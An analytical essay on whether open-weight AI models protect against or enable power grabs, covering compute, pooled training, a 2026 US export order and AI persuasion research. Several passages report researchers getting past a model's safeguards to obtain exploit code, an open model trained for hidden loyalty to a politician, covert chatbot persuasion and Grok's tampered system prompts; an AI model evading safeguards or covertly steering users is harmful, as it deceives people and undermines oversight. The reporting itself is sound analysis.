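| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 15,625 |

Ten chips is a bare minimum, because the weights leave almost no memory for the work itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for serving customers, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. But QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the model further, so it fits on eight H200s. These choices change the number of copies but hardly affect the ratio between the two owners, which stays at or above 10,000 to one.

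How much that ratio matters depends on the task. Ten copies are plenty for checking a long bill, but far too few to read a whole country's messages or to search all of an army's software for flaws before an opponent with 100,000 copies does.

Few parties could be the larger owner of AI chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) put the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, so a million would be about 6 per cent of it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer AI chips. People elsewhere can run a smaller model on ordinary servers or rent chips abroad, but renting makes them dependent again on a supplier who can cut them off.

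An owner with more electricity can run more copies of a model, but relying on so much power could make it vulnerable in a crisis. The largest data centres are heading for more than a gigawatt each, as much as some of the world's biggest aluminium smelters use, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem*. Nobody can hide a site like that, and a government that controls the grid can cut its power. A few servers in a basement are easier to hide, but they can run only a few copies.

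### Data, staff and money

A government can search tax records, police files and perhaps phone records to find its opponents. Its opponents can download the same model, but not those files. They also need a way to reach people. The leaders of past coups seized the radio station, and a modern equivalent might be an app store or a social network. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, points out that Google published the core of Android, which now runs on about 67 per cent of the world's phones, but kept control of search and the Play Store. Phone makers can build on the code, but most of their customers still get their apps through Google.

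Organisations also struggle to put open models to work. In a 2026 survey of 1,410 developers that Ramakrishnan cites, 51 per cent of teams using open models got a product into real use, compared with 63 per cent of teams using closed ones. With closed models, the success rate rose from 54 per cent at the smallest companies to 73 per cent at the largest, but with open models it rose only from 53 to 57 per cent. Teams using open models have to assemble the security controls and technical support that a closed vendor would supply. The survey covers commercial products, but a court or a newspaper would probably find open models even harder to deploy because it has fewer engineers.

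People resisting a power grab can buy chips and hire staff if they have money and time, but they can't buy a working data centre in the week of a coup, and a government can freeze their bank accounts.

### Authority and force

In June 2026, Anthropic had some of the world's best models along with the chips, staff and money to run them. The US government still took two of those models offline with an export order. The order covered only foreign nationals, Ramakrishnan notes, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users and had to cut everyone off. The government could do this without a better model because it had legal authority and Anthropic complied.

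Authority has effect only while people obey it. An excellent AI system might help a court write a better ruling, and write it faster, against a president who dissolves the legislature, but the court would still depend on officials and soldiers to enforce the ruling.

Of the assets needed to resist a power grab, armed force is the one that publishing a model's weights spreads least. A model can help design a drone, but building thousands of them takes factories, parts and months of work. Publishing the weights also doesn't change who controls an army's robots.

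### Why "open" AI can leave power concentrated

Critics have argued since at least 2023 that openness does less to spread power than its supporters suggest. In a paper that year, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West wrote that AI relies on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Their later version of the argument in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), contends that people wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI, and that talk of openness often diverts attention from how few companies develop and deploy large systems.

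Ramakrishnan argues that free software has never ended concentration in an industry. It makes one layer of the industry cheap, and the profit moves to a neighbouring layer. Linux runs about 90 per cent of public cloud infrastructure, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud business. Free models could likewise shift profit to the companies that sell chips and computing power. Nvidia publishes its own models, and it benefits from having many customers who train and run AI rather than a few labs large enough to design their own chips.

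Ramakrishnan still thinks open weights matter, because they give customers "a credible right to exit". A bank that can move its work to a downloaded model doesn't have to accept whatever price or rules its vendor sets. He runs an AI insurance business, which benefits from wider use of AI, whether open or closed.

The two arguments are compatible, because open weights can weaken the companies that sell access to models while strengthening those that own the data centres. Open weights would therefore protect better against a lab whose leaders hoped to make a country dependent on their AI than against a cloud company. They would protect least against a president, whose power does not come from selling models.

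### Using a model and improving it

When OpenAI announced its plan to share its research, some critics feared that anyone with an open model could become a frontier lab. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by one of those critics, now calls this fear outdated. People with an open model can "use it but not improve upon it", because the best models take enormous computing power to train.

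Ramakrishnan explains the difference by comparing models with Linux. Thousands of programmers can each fix a small part of Linux, and everyone gets the combined result. Nobody can repair a file of weights this way. Making a model generally more capable takes data, experts and a training run that few organisations can afford. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open-source projects run mainly on their contributors' time, while someone has to pay for the hardware and energy to train a model.

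"Not improve" is a little too strong. People can fine-tune a model for a particular job, and they can build better software around it. In May 2026, an outside team's software for running Anthropic's models scored 21.8 points higher than Anthropic's own Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, without changing the models' weights. Ramakrishnan reports that eight weeks later the labs had adopted the same techniques, and only about three points separated the leading systems.

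A downloaded model falls further behind the leader's each time the leader trains a better one. Suppose the opponents of a power grab have a model six months behind the leader's, and developers then stop publishing. A year later, the opponents are 18 months behind, however well they have used it. The leader can also use its chips both to run copies of today's model and to train the next one. A downloaded model might be enough in a coup that lasts a weekend, but it is a much weaker defence against a leader who dismantles a democracy over ten years.

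### Can people pool what they have?

People without large data centres could combine their chips, as Howard suggested gamers might do. The main obstacle is the speed of communication between chips. In a data centre, chips exchange results over extremely fast links after every small step of training. Epoch AI calculates that the same method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over ordinary home connections.

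Researchers have found ways to train a model over the internet with much less communication between participants. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant train alone for about 20 minutes, then send a summary of the changes to the model, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Sharing these summaries took only 70 seconds per round. At least 70 participants joined at some point, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round. As of March 2026, the resulting model was the largest anyone had trained over the internet. It scored 67.1 per cent on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

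Each of Lidin and colleagues' participants needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so they were not gamers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) came closer to Howard's idea in *Agora*. They split the model itself, so that each participant held only a few of its layers and could use a home graphics card. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most with consumer chips, trained a model called Pluralis-8B. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run was 63 per cent as efficient as training in a data centre.

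The open project Marin instead relied on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The announcement lists 1 December as the scheduled end of the main stage of training. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes a team of ten that publishes its code, data and results during training.

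The table compares these projects with two commercial models. The figures for Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B are based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

| Model | Source of the chips | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 data-centre chips | 4.8 × 10²³ |
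| Marin 535B | 792 donated chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 (speculative estimate) | OpenAI | About 6 × 10²⁵ |

One gift of fewer than 800 chips provided about 100 times as much training compute as the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B. GPT-5 probably took about 20 times as much compute to train as Marin and more than 100 times as much as Covenant-72B. It dates from August 2025, so the latest frontier models may have taken more.

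Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, pooled projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Paying participants can attract more hardware, and the Bitcoin network has drawn about $30 billion of equipment this way. Covenant-72B's participants also earned rewards through a blockchain, and in April 2026 the network behind that model planned a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Public computers are another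 possible source of chips. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about that size on shared European machines.

The largest companies can use distributed training too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that reducing communication between chips helps volunteers cooperate but also lets a cloud giant link data centres in different places. Epoch AI sketches a single 10-gigawatt training run spread across about a dozen sites. Progress in distributed training may therefore help the leading company as much as its challengers.

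A pooled project can also depend on a few companies. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, and one gatekeeper program decided who could join the Pluralis-8B run. A government could put pressure on Cloudflare or on whoever ran the gatekeeper program. Avraham and colleagues also designed their system so that no participant ever holds all the weights, which keeps the model's value within the group. If the group broke up under pressure, no member would have a complete model to run.

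Pooling looks more promising for improving a model that already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Different machines can generate these attempts with little communication. Epoch AI reports that the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Resisters could adapt a published model with the same method, but somebody would first have to publish a good one.

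### Who already has enough?

Other national governments are the closest match to General Electric. They have money, legal authority and armed forces, and many have no frontier developer of their own. Open weights could help them resist a company or a foreign state that tried to dominate the world with AI. But a government that can run a foreign model "has not thereby acquired the capacity to train" one, as Gomes puts it, so its position could weaken if developers stopped publishing weights. Foreign governments are also poorly placed to stop a coup inside another country. A state or provincial government in that country may be better placed, since it has its own officials, police and courts.

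Large companies have the chips, engineers and customers that most others lack. With a good open model, a cloud company could quickly offer an alternative to a lab that abused its position. The cloud company would be much less able to resist its own government, which can withdraw contracts and issue orders like the one Anthropic obeyed.

Courts and legislatures have authority, and most of their work needs only a few copies of a model. Open weights could help them examine evidence or a government's software without asking the government's supplier for permission. The benefit would be limited, because a lack of analysis is seldom the reason courts fail to stop a coup.

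An army has the most decisive asset, armed force. Its engineers could run an open model on computers they control and use it to check a contractor's work. Whether that protects anyone depends on the army's loyalty, because the same model would be equally useful to officers planning a coup.

The public has few AI chips but can refuse to work or cooperate. People with open models could organise strikes more effectively and find out sooner what their government is doing. But open weights also make it cheaper for employers and governments to automate the strikers' jobs.

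## Do open weights restrain governments or free them from restraint?

A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, and a company can refuse to let a government use one. Published weights weaken both powers. Citizens with a copy can keep running the model after the government objects, and officials with a copy can do so after the developer objects. Both powers were tested at Anthropic in 2026. In February it refused terms that the Pentagon demanded, and in June it switched off its best models on the government's orders.

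### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It offered Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 pm and the first error message at 9:59, a little over four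 and a half hours after the order.

*U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, from Cyber Security News, reports that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users. US export rules also treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside an American office. The letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

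The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the Commerce Department to lift the restrictions.

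On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. DW reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to its strongest models and computing power for their testing and research.

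Officials took a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users off the market in one evening, without publishing their reasons. For several days afterwards, the only outside organisations that could use Mythos 5 were those the government had approved. There is no public evidence that the government wanted to disarm political opponents, but a president planning a coup could use the same power to take a model from everyone except loyal agencies, and could describe the order as a safety measure.

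### What downloaded weights would have changed

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, anyone who had downloaded them before the order and had enough chips could have kept using the model. The order also covered transfers between foreign countries, so the government might have prosecuted people for passing copies on, but it could not have deleted the files. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

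This comparison overstates the case for open weights, because the government would probably never have allowed Anthropic to publish them. Many of Fable 5's safeguards were separate filters running on Anthropic's service, so people who downloaded the weights would have had something close to Mythos 5. A government that reacted so strongly to one narrow way around the filters would hardly have tolerated a release without them.

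The realistic open alternative was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was released the day after the order and was well behind Fable 5 on general benchmarks. Many customers had no urgent need for an open model because they could still use Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Downloaded weights would be far more valuable if a government switched off every closed model at once. People who could run the best open model would then lose only the difference in capability between it and the best closed one.

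Governments elsewhere have good reason to want this insurance. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that they learned from the suspension that depending on American AI is a risk. It describes the release of GLM-5.2, and of a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government a day later, as responses to the order. Nobody can train a leading model that quickly, so the order could have affected only when the models were released and how they were marketed. Still, the problem that export lawyers faced in June was also a problem for foreign ministers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that an expert at a panel that month predicted much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

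Many governments were already using open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, 17 from scratch, and four did both.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the government could use Claude. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, US forces reportedly used Claude in January 2026 during an operation in Venezuela, through a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

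The government gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the government would either designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing private production. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation barred the Pentagon and its partners from using the company's products, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The president also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

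Anthropic sued in March, and the courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

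The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability also lets a vendor refuse to help with mass surveillance. A government that takes the ruling seriously has a reason to prefer open-weight models, which no vendor can change or withdraw.

### A state with its own copy

A government that wants to avoid such a dispute can download an open model and run it on its own machines. Its engineers can remove the guardrails, then train the model on examples of obedience to the head of state. They can keep it on a closed network, where the developer can't see what anyone asks it. The resulting model would be overtly loyal to one person. Lamerton and Roger have already trained an open model to favour a chosen politician in particular situations, and overt loyalty should be easier to produce because nobody has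 to hide it from auditors.

Governments can do much of this without the best model. A security service that wants to sort intercepted messages by political opinion can probably do it with a year-old model. The service would need to run many copies, though, which favours a state with its own data centres over the people it is watching.

Open models are already in military use. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a US government report, warned that rival countries could build them into military and intelligence planning. In August 2026, an article excerpted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the Chinese military's adoption of Chinese open-weight models as a threat to Americans. Some models are also under political control, though that control usually starts with the developer. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that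 the Chinese Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads with them.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a March 2026 preprint by Jared Grogan, welcomes the independence that open weights give a state. Grogan argues that a private company has no authority to forbid uses that a sovereign government considers lawful. Grogan therefore calls open weights "the most governable architecture", even though they look like a loss of control, because no vendor can take them away. The argument has some democratic force, since it is hard to justify letting an unelected company such as Anthropic veto an elected government's defence policy in a country where the law still constrains the people in office. But Grogan pays little attention to what happens when those people stop obeying the law or rewrite it, so that allowing "all lawful use" means allowing whatever the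 ruler wants.

Some of the paper's factual claims are also too strong. It says open models have reached frontier performance, but estimates from later in 2026 put them four to ten months behind, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* puts their performance about 15 per cent below that of closed systems. Grogan also notes that most leading open reasoning models are Chinese. An American army worried about where its software comes from may not want to use them, and would then have to choose between weaker American open models and American vendors.

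None of this undermines the paper's central point that a state with the weights, chips and competent engineers doesn't need a vendor's permission to use the model. Whether that is worrying depends on how much the need for permission restrained the state before.

### How much is a vendor's refusal worth?

A vendor's ability to refuse may not restrain a government much. The government can punish a vendor that refuses, as happened to Anthropic, or threaten to compel it. It can also buy from a competitor with fewer objections, or write its contracts to prevent refusals. Grogan reports that new federal procurement rules, still in development in March, would require AI vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. Such contracts would give officials much of the freedom that open weights offer, even when the models are closed.

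Refusal is an even weaker check when the vendor doesn't deal directly with the final user. If the reports about Venezuela are correct, the military got Claude through Palantir, and the dispute escalated only after journalists learned of it. No evidence links the June export order to the February refusal, but a company that may need the government's permission to sell its best model has a reason to be more accommodating next time. A vendor whose own leaders support a power grab won't refuse to help with it.

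On the other hand, Anthropic did not give way on either exception, and the government lost the use of some of the world's best models. More importantly, the refusal made the demand public. Legislators, judges and journalists learned that the Pentagon would not accept a ban on using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans. If officials had been running an open model on a classified network, they would not have needed a company's agreement, and the public might have heard nothing. A soldier who refuses an order can also bring it to public attention, even if another soldier carries it out.

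A refusal also delays a government and causes it political trouble. The government has to find a legal basis for coercion and defend it in court, where it may lose, as happened in California. These obstacles only exist where courts are independent. They are most useful early in an attempt to dismantle a democracy, when a leader still needs officials and allies to believe that everything is legal.

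Open weights make it harder for vendors to deny a government AI by refusing together. If a few companies controlled every capable model and all of them refused, a government without its own developer would have no capable model to use. With open weights, it can use models comparable to those the closed labs released four to ten months earlier. A short lag therefore helps a government that vendors have refused as much as it helps citizens whom a government has cut off. The older capabilities are more likely to be good enough for the government, since it already has the chips, police files and officers.

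### Cutting off the supply

Open weights can provide years of protection against a switch-off only if developers keep publishing new ones, and most of the strongest come from China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting these models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder because the Chinese government can't switch off copies already in Europe, but it can stop new models from leaving China.

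Chinese officials have considered restricting the release of open weights. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and that the options went as far as barring public release (CNAS, 2026). Nine days later, President Xi Jinping called for the encouragement of open source in a speech in Shanghai, which some observers thought settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in that speech, and concludes that the government wants both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

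On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes rules that differ sharply from the American order in June.

| | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
| Foreigners' use of a model through a service | Needs a licence | Exempt |
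| Sending the model itself abroad | Needs a licence | Restricted or prohibited if it contains listed technology |
| Technology already published | Not relevant, because both models were closed | Exempt |

The draft would still let foreigners use a Chinese model through a service, which its operator can cut off, but would give Beijing more say over copies that foreigners could keep. How much more is unclear. The ministry promised simplified licences for exports of open-source technology, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from Chinese state media, describes a fairly narrow ban. It would apply to the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and to AI agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure. But the article also quotes a researcher who describes "core" large models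 as prohibited and "important" ones as restricted, and officials could interpret both words broadly.

Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, although exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once. CNAS, introducing its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, described the proposal as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can. Even this reading weakens the case for open weights as a long-term safeguard, because people resisting a government over ten years would depend on another government continuing to let its companies publish weights.

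American politicians have also discussed blocking the same models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July reopened a debate in Washington about whether open weights should face restrictions like those on advanced chips, according to the risk consultancy AKE's *China* (2026). US government tests offer some support for restrictions. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to the article excerpted by CNAS in August. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

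A broader American ban would face legal and practical obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. The House chairs themselves warned that removing Chinese models from American companies later would take years. Individuals could keep their copies, and a determined opposition group would do so. But banks, hospitals, universities and state governments would mostly obey, and they are the organisations with enough chips and staff to make good use of a large model. A ban could therefore stop many of the people best placed to resist a president from using the banned models, even if no copies were deleted.

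### Which governments gain the most freedom?

An autocratic government with no frontier developer of its own probably gains the most from open weights. It can't easily punish a foreign vendor for refusing to help, so a refusal is a real obstacle, and open weights remove it. Once the government has a model, its own courts and newspapers do little to restrain how it uses it. Open weights may help its opponents too, but a government that can search homes and seize computers will usually benefit more from the same model.

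For a democracy in the same position, protection from foreign pressure matters more. Its main worry is that Washington or Beijing will cut off its access to AI, as Washington did to everyone in June, and its own institutions still limit how its officials use AI. Open weights make it harder for a foreign power to dominate such a country. But if its institutions began to fail, whoever was dismantling them could use the models the country had adopted to stay independent.

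Open weights give China's government little new freedom at home, because Chinese developers already cannot refuse it. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the state holds equity stakes in leading AI firms and that every public-facing AI service must pass a security assessment. Open release restrains Beijing slightly, because Beijing gives up the ability to withdraw the released models from foreigners, but it can decide how much of that ability to give up.

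The United States is the hardest case because it has both the companies that might refuse the government and the power to coerce them. While its courts remain independent, open weights probably free an ambitious president more than they restrain one, because a vendor's refusal forces the government to argue its case in public and open weights let officials avoid that. If the courts had already given in, a vendor's refusal would offer little protection, and downloaded models would be among the few that the president could not switch off.

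## Can AI advisors that people run themselves protect them from manipulation?

An AI advisor that runs on its user's own computer keeps the user's questions private, and its maker can't change it without the user's knowledge. This protects people against a company or government that controls a popular chatbot. But the advisor still has any slant its maker trained into it, and a model that fits on a phone or laptop is much weaker than the best hosted ones. Researchers have found several ways to help people resist a manipulative chatbot, but none of the experiments described below used an advisor running on the participant's own computer.

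### How one owner could steer millions of people

Epistemic capture is a condition in which whoever controls people's AI advisors can steer what they believe. It could begin with many people relying on a few chatbots for news and advice because they are convenient. The owner of one chatbot could then retrain it or change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. The change would reach all users at once without their seeing it. Because each user sees only their own conversations, they couldn't easily tell that millions of others were being steered the same way. A newspaper owner can also slant coverage, but anyone can compare the paper with last week's.

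Many people will stay at home during a power grab if they think resistance is hopeless or unjustified, so those attempting one would not have to convince anyone that dictatorship is good. If soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, as Singh argues, a chatbot could serve the same purpose as a captured radio station by telling them that the rest of the army had changed sides. A president who was dismantling the courts could have a chatbot tell citizens that each step was legal and that few people were protesting. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, also worries that people may not notice a power grab in time. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, summarizes her as saying that economic dependence weakens people's ability to resist, while a degraded information environment keeps them from seeing what is happening.

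### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject, in which 19 models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to one version of GPT-4o moved almost 12 points further towards the model's side than people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

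The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, not all of which were true. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Making a model larger had less effect on its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute would add only 1.6 points, so a leader's bigger model may not be much more persuasive.

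Special training made more difference, and it also worked on open models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Llama's persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, which matched or beat that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A would-be autocrat can therefore use the same open weights that give citizens an advisor to produce propaganda cheaply.

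AI can also out-argue experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against elite debaters, among others, in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and been paid to do research. Its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Participants were very poor at telling when a persuader was making false claims. But among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

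Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Open weights weaken this control, since users can retrain a model that refuses to argue for their side.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 14,779 people, a short conversation with an AI made participants more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause, so a leader might find AI more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. But signing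 a petition takes far less commitment than joining a coup or resisting one.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to epistemic capture in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

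Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on monthly payments of $1,500, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work, since 40 per cent of the people it targeted never encountered the subject. The targeted people also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

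This is good evidence that a company would struggle to shift opinion on a chosen issue through subtle hints. It is less reassuring about a political crisis. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, but during a coup users would raise politics themselves. They would also ask about facts they couldn't easily check, such as whether the army had split, and people may be easier to mislead about those than about a policy. The experiment used deliberately restrained instructions, whereas a determined owner could train a model to be more persuasive.

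### How Grok's owner changed its politics

The best-documented changes to a chatbot's political behaviour involve Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. When a user asked why, Grok answered that its creators had told it to, according to an AFP report carried by Space Daily. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, as it had after an incident in February. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that whoever made the change had got around its review process. The company then published Grok's system prompts.

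Other changes followed Musk's own complaints. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. Fortune (2025) reported that users noticed a shift to the right in early July, after Grok received new instructions to assume that some media information was biased. Soon afterwards Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of Grok's directives, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

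To measure the shift, the New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times' figures in FlowingData (2025). A chatbot's owner can evidently change its politics quickly, though not yet very precisely.

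Outsiders discovered all this without Grok's weights. Some of the changes were too crude to miss, and reporters could recreate earlier versions by using the old prompts. That method would not work if a company retrained its model and withdrew the previous one, but anyone who had downloaded the old weights could still compare the two versions.

### What a local advisor offers

Besides privacy and a fixed version, a local advisor gives its users control of the system prompt. For example, they can tell the model to give the strongest argument against its own answer. They can also ask the same question of several models, perhaps one American and one Chinese, and investigate where the answers differ.

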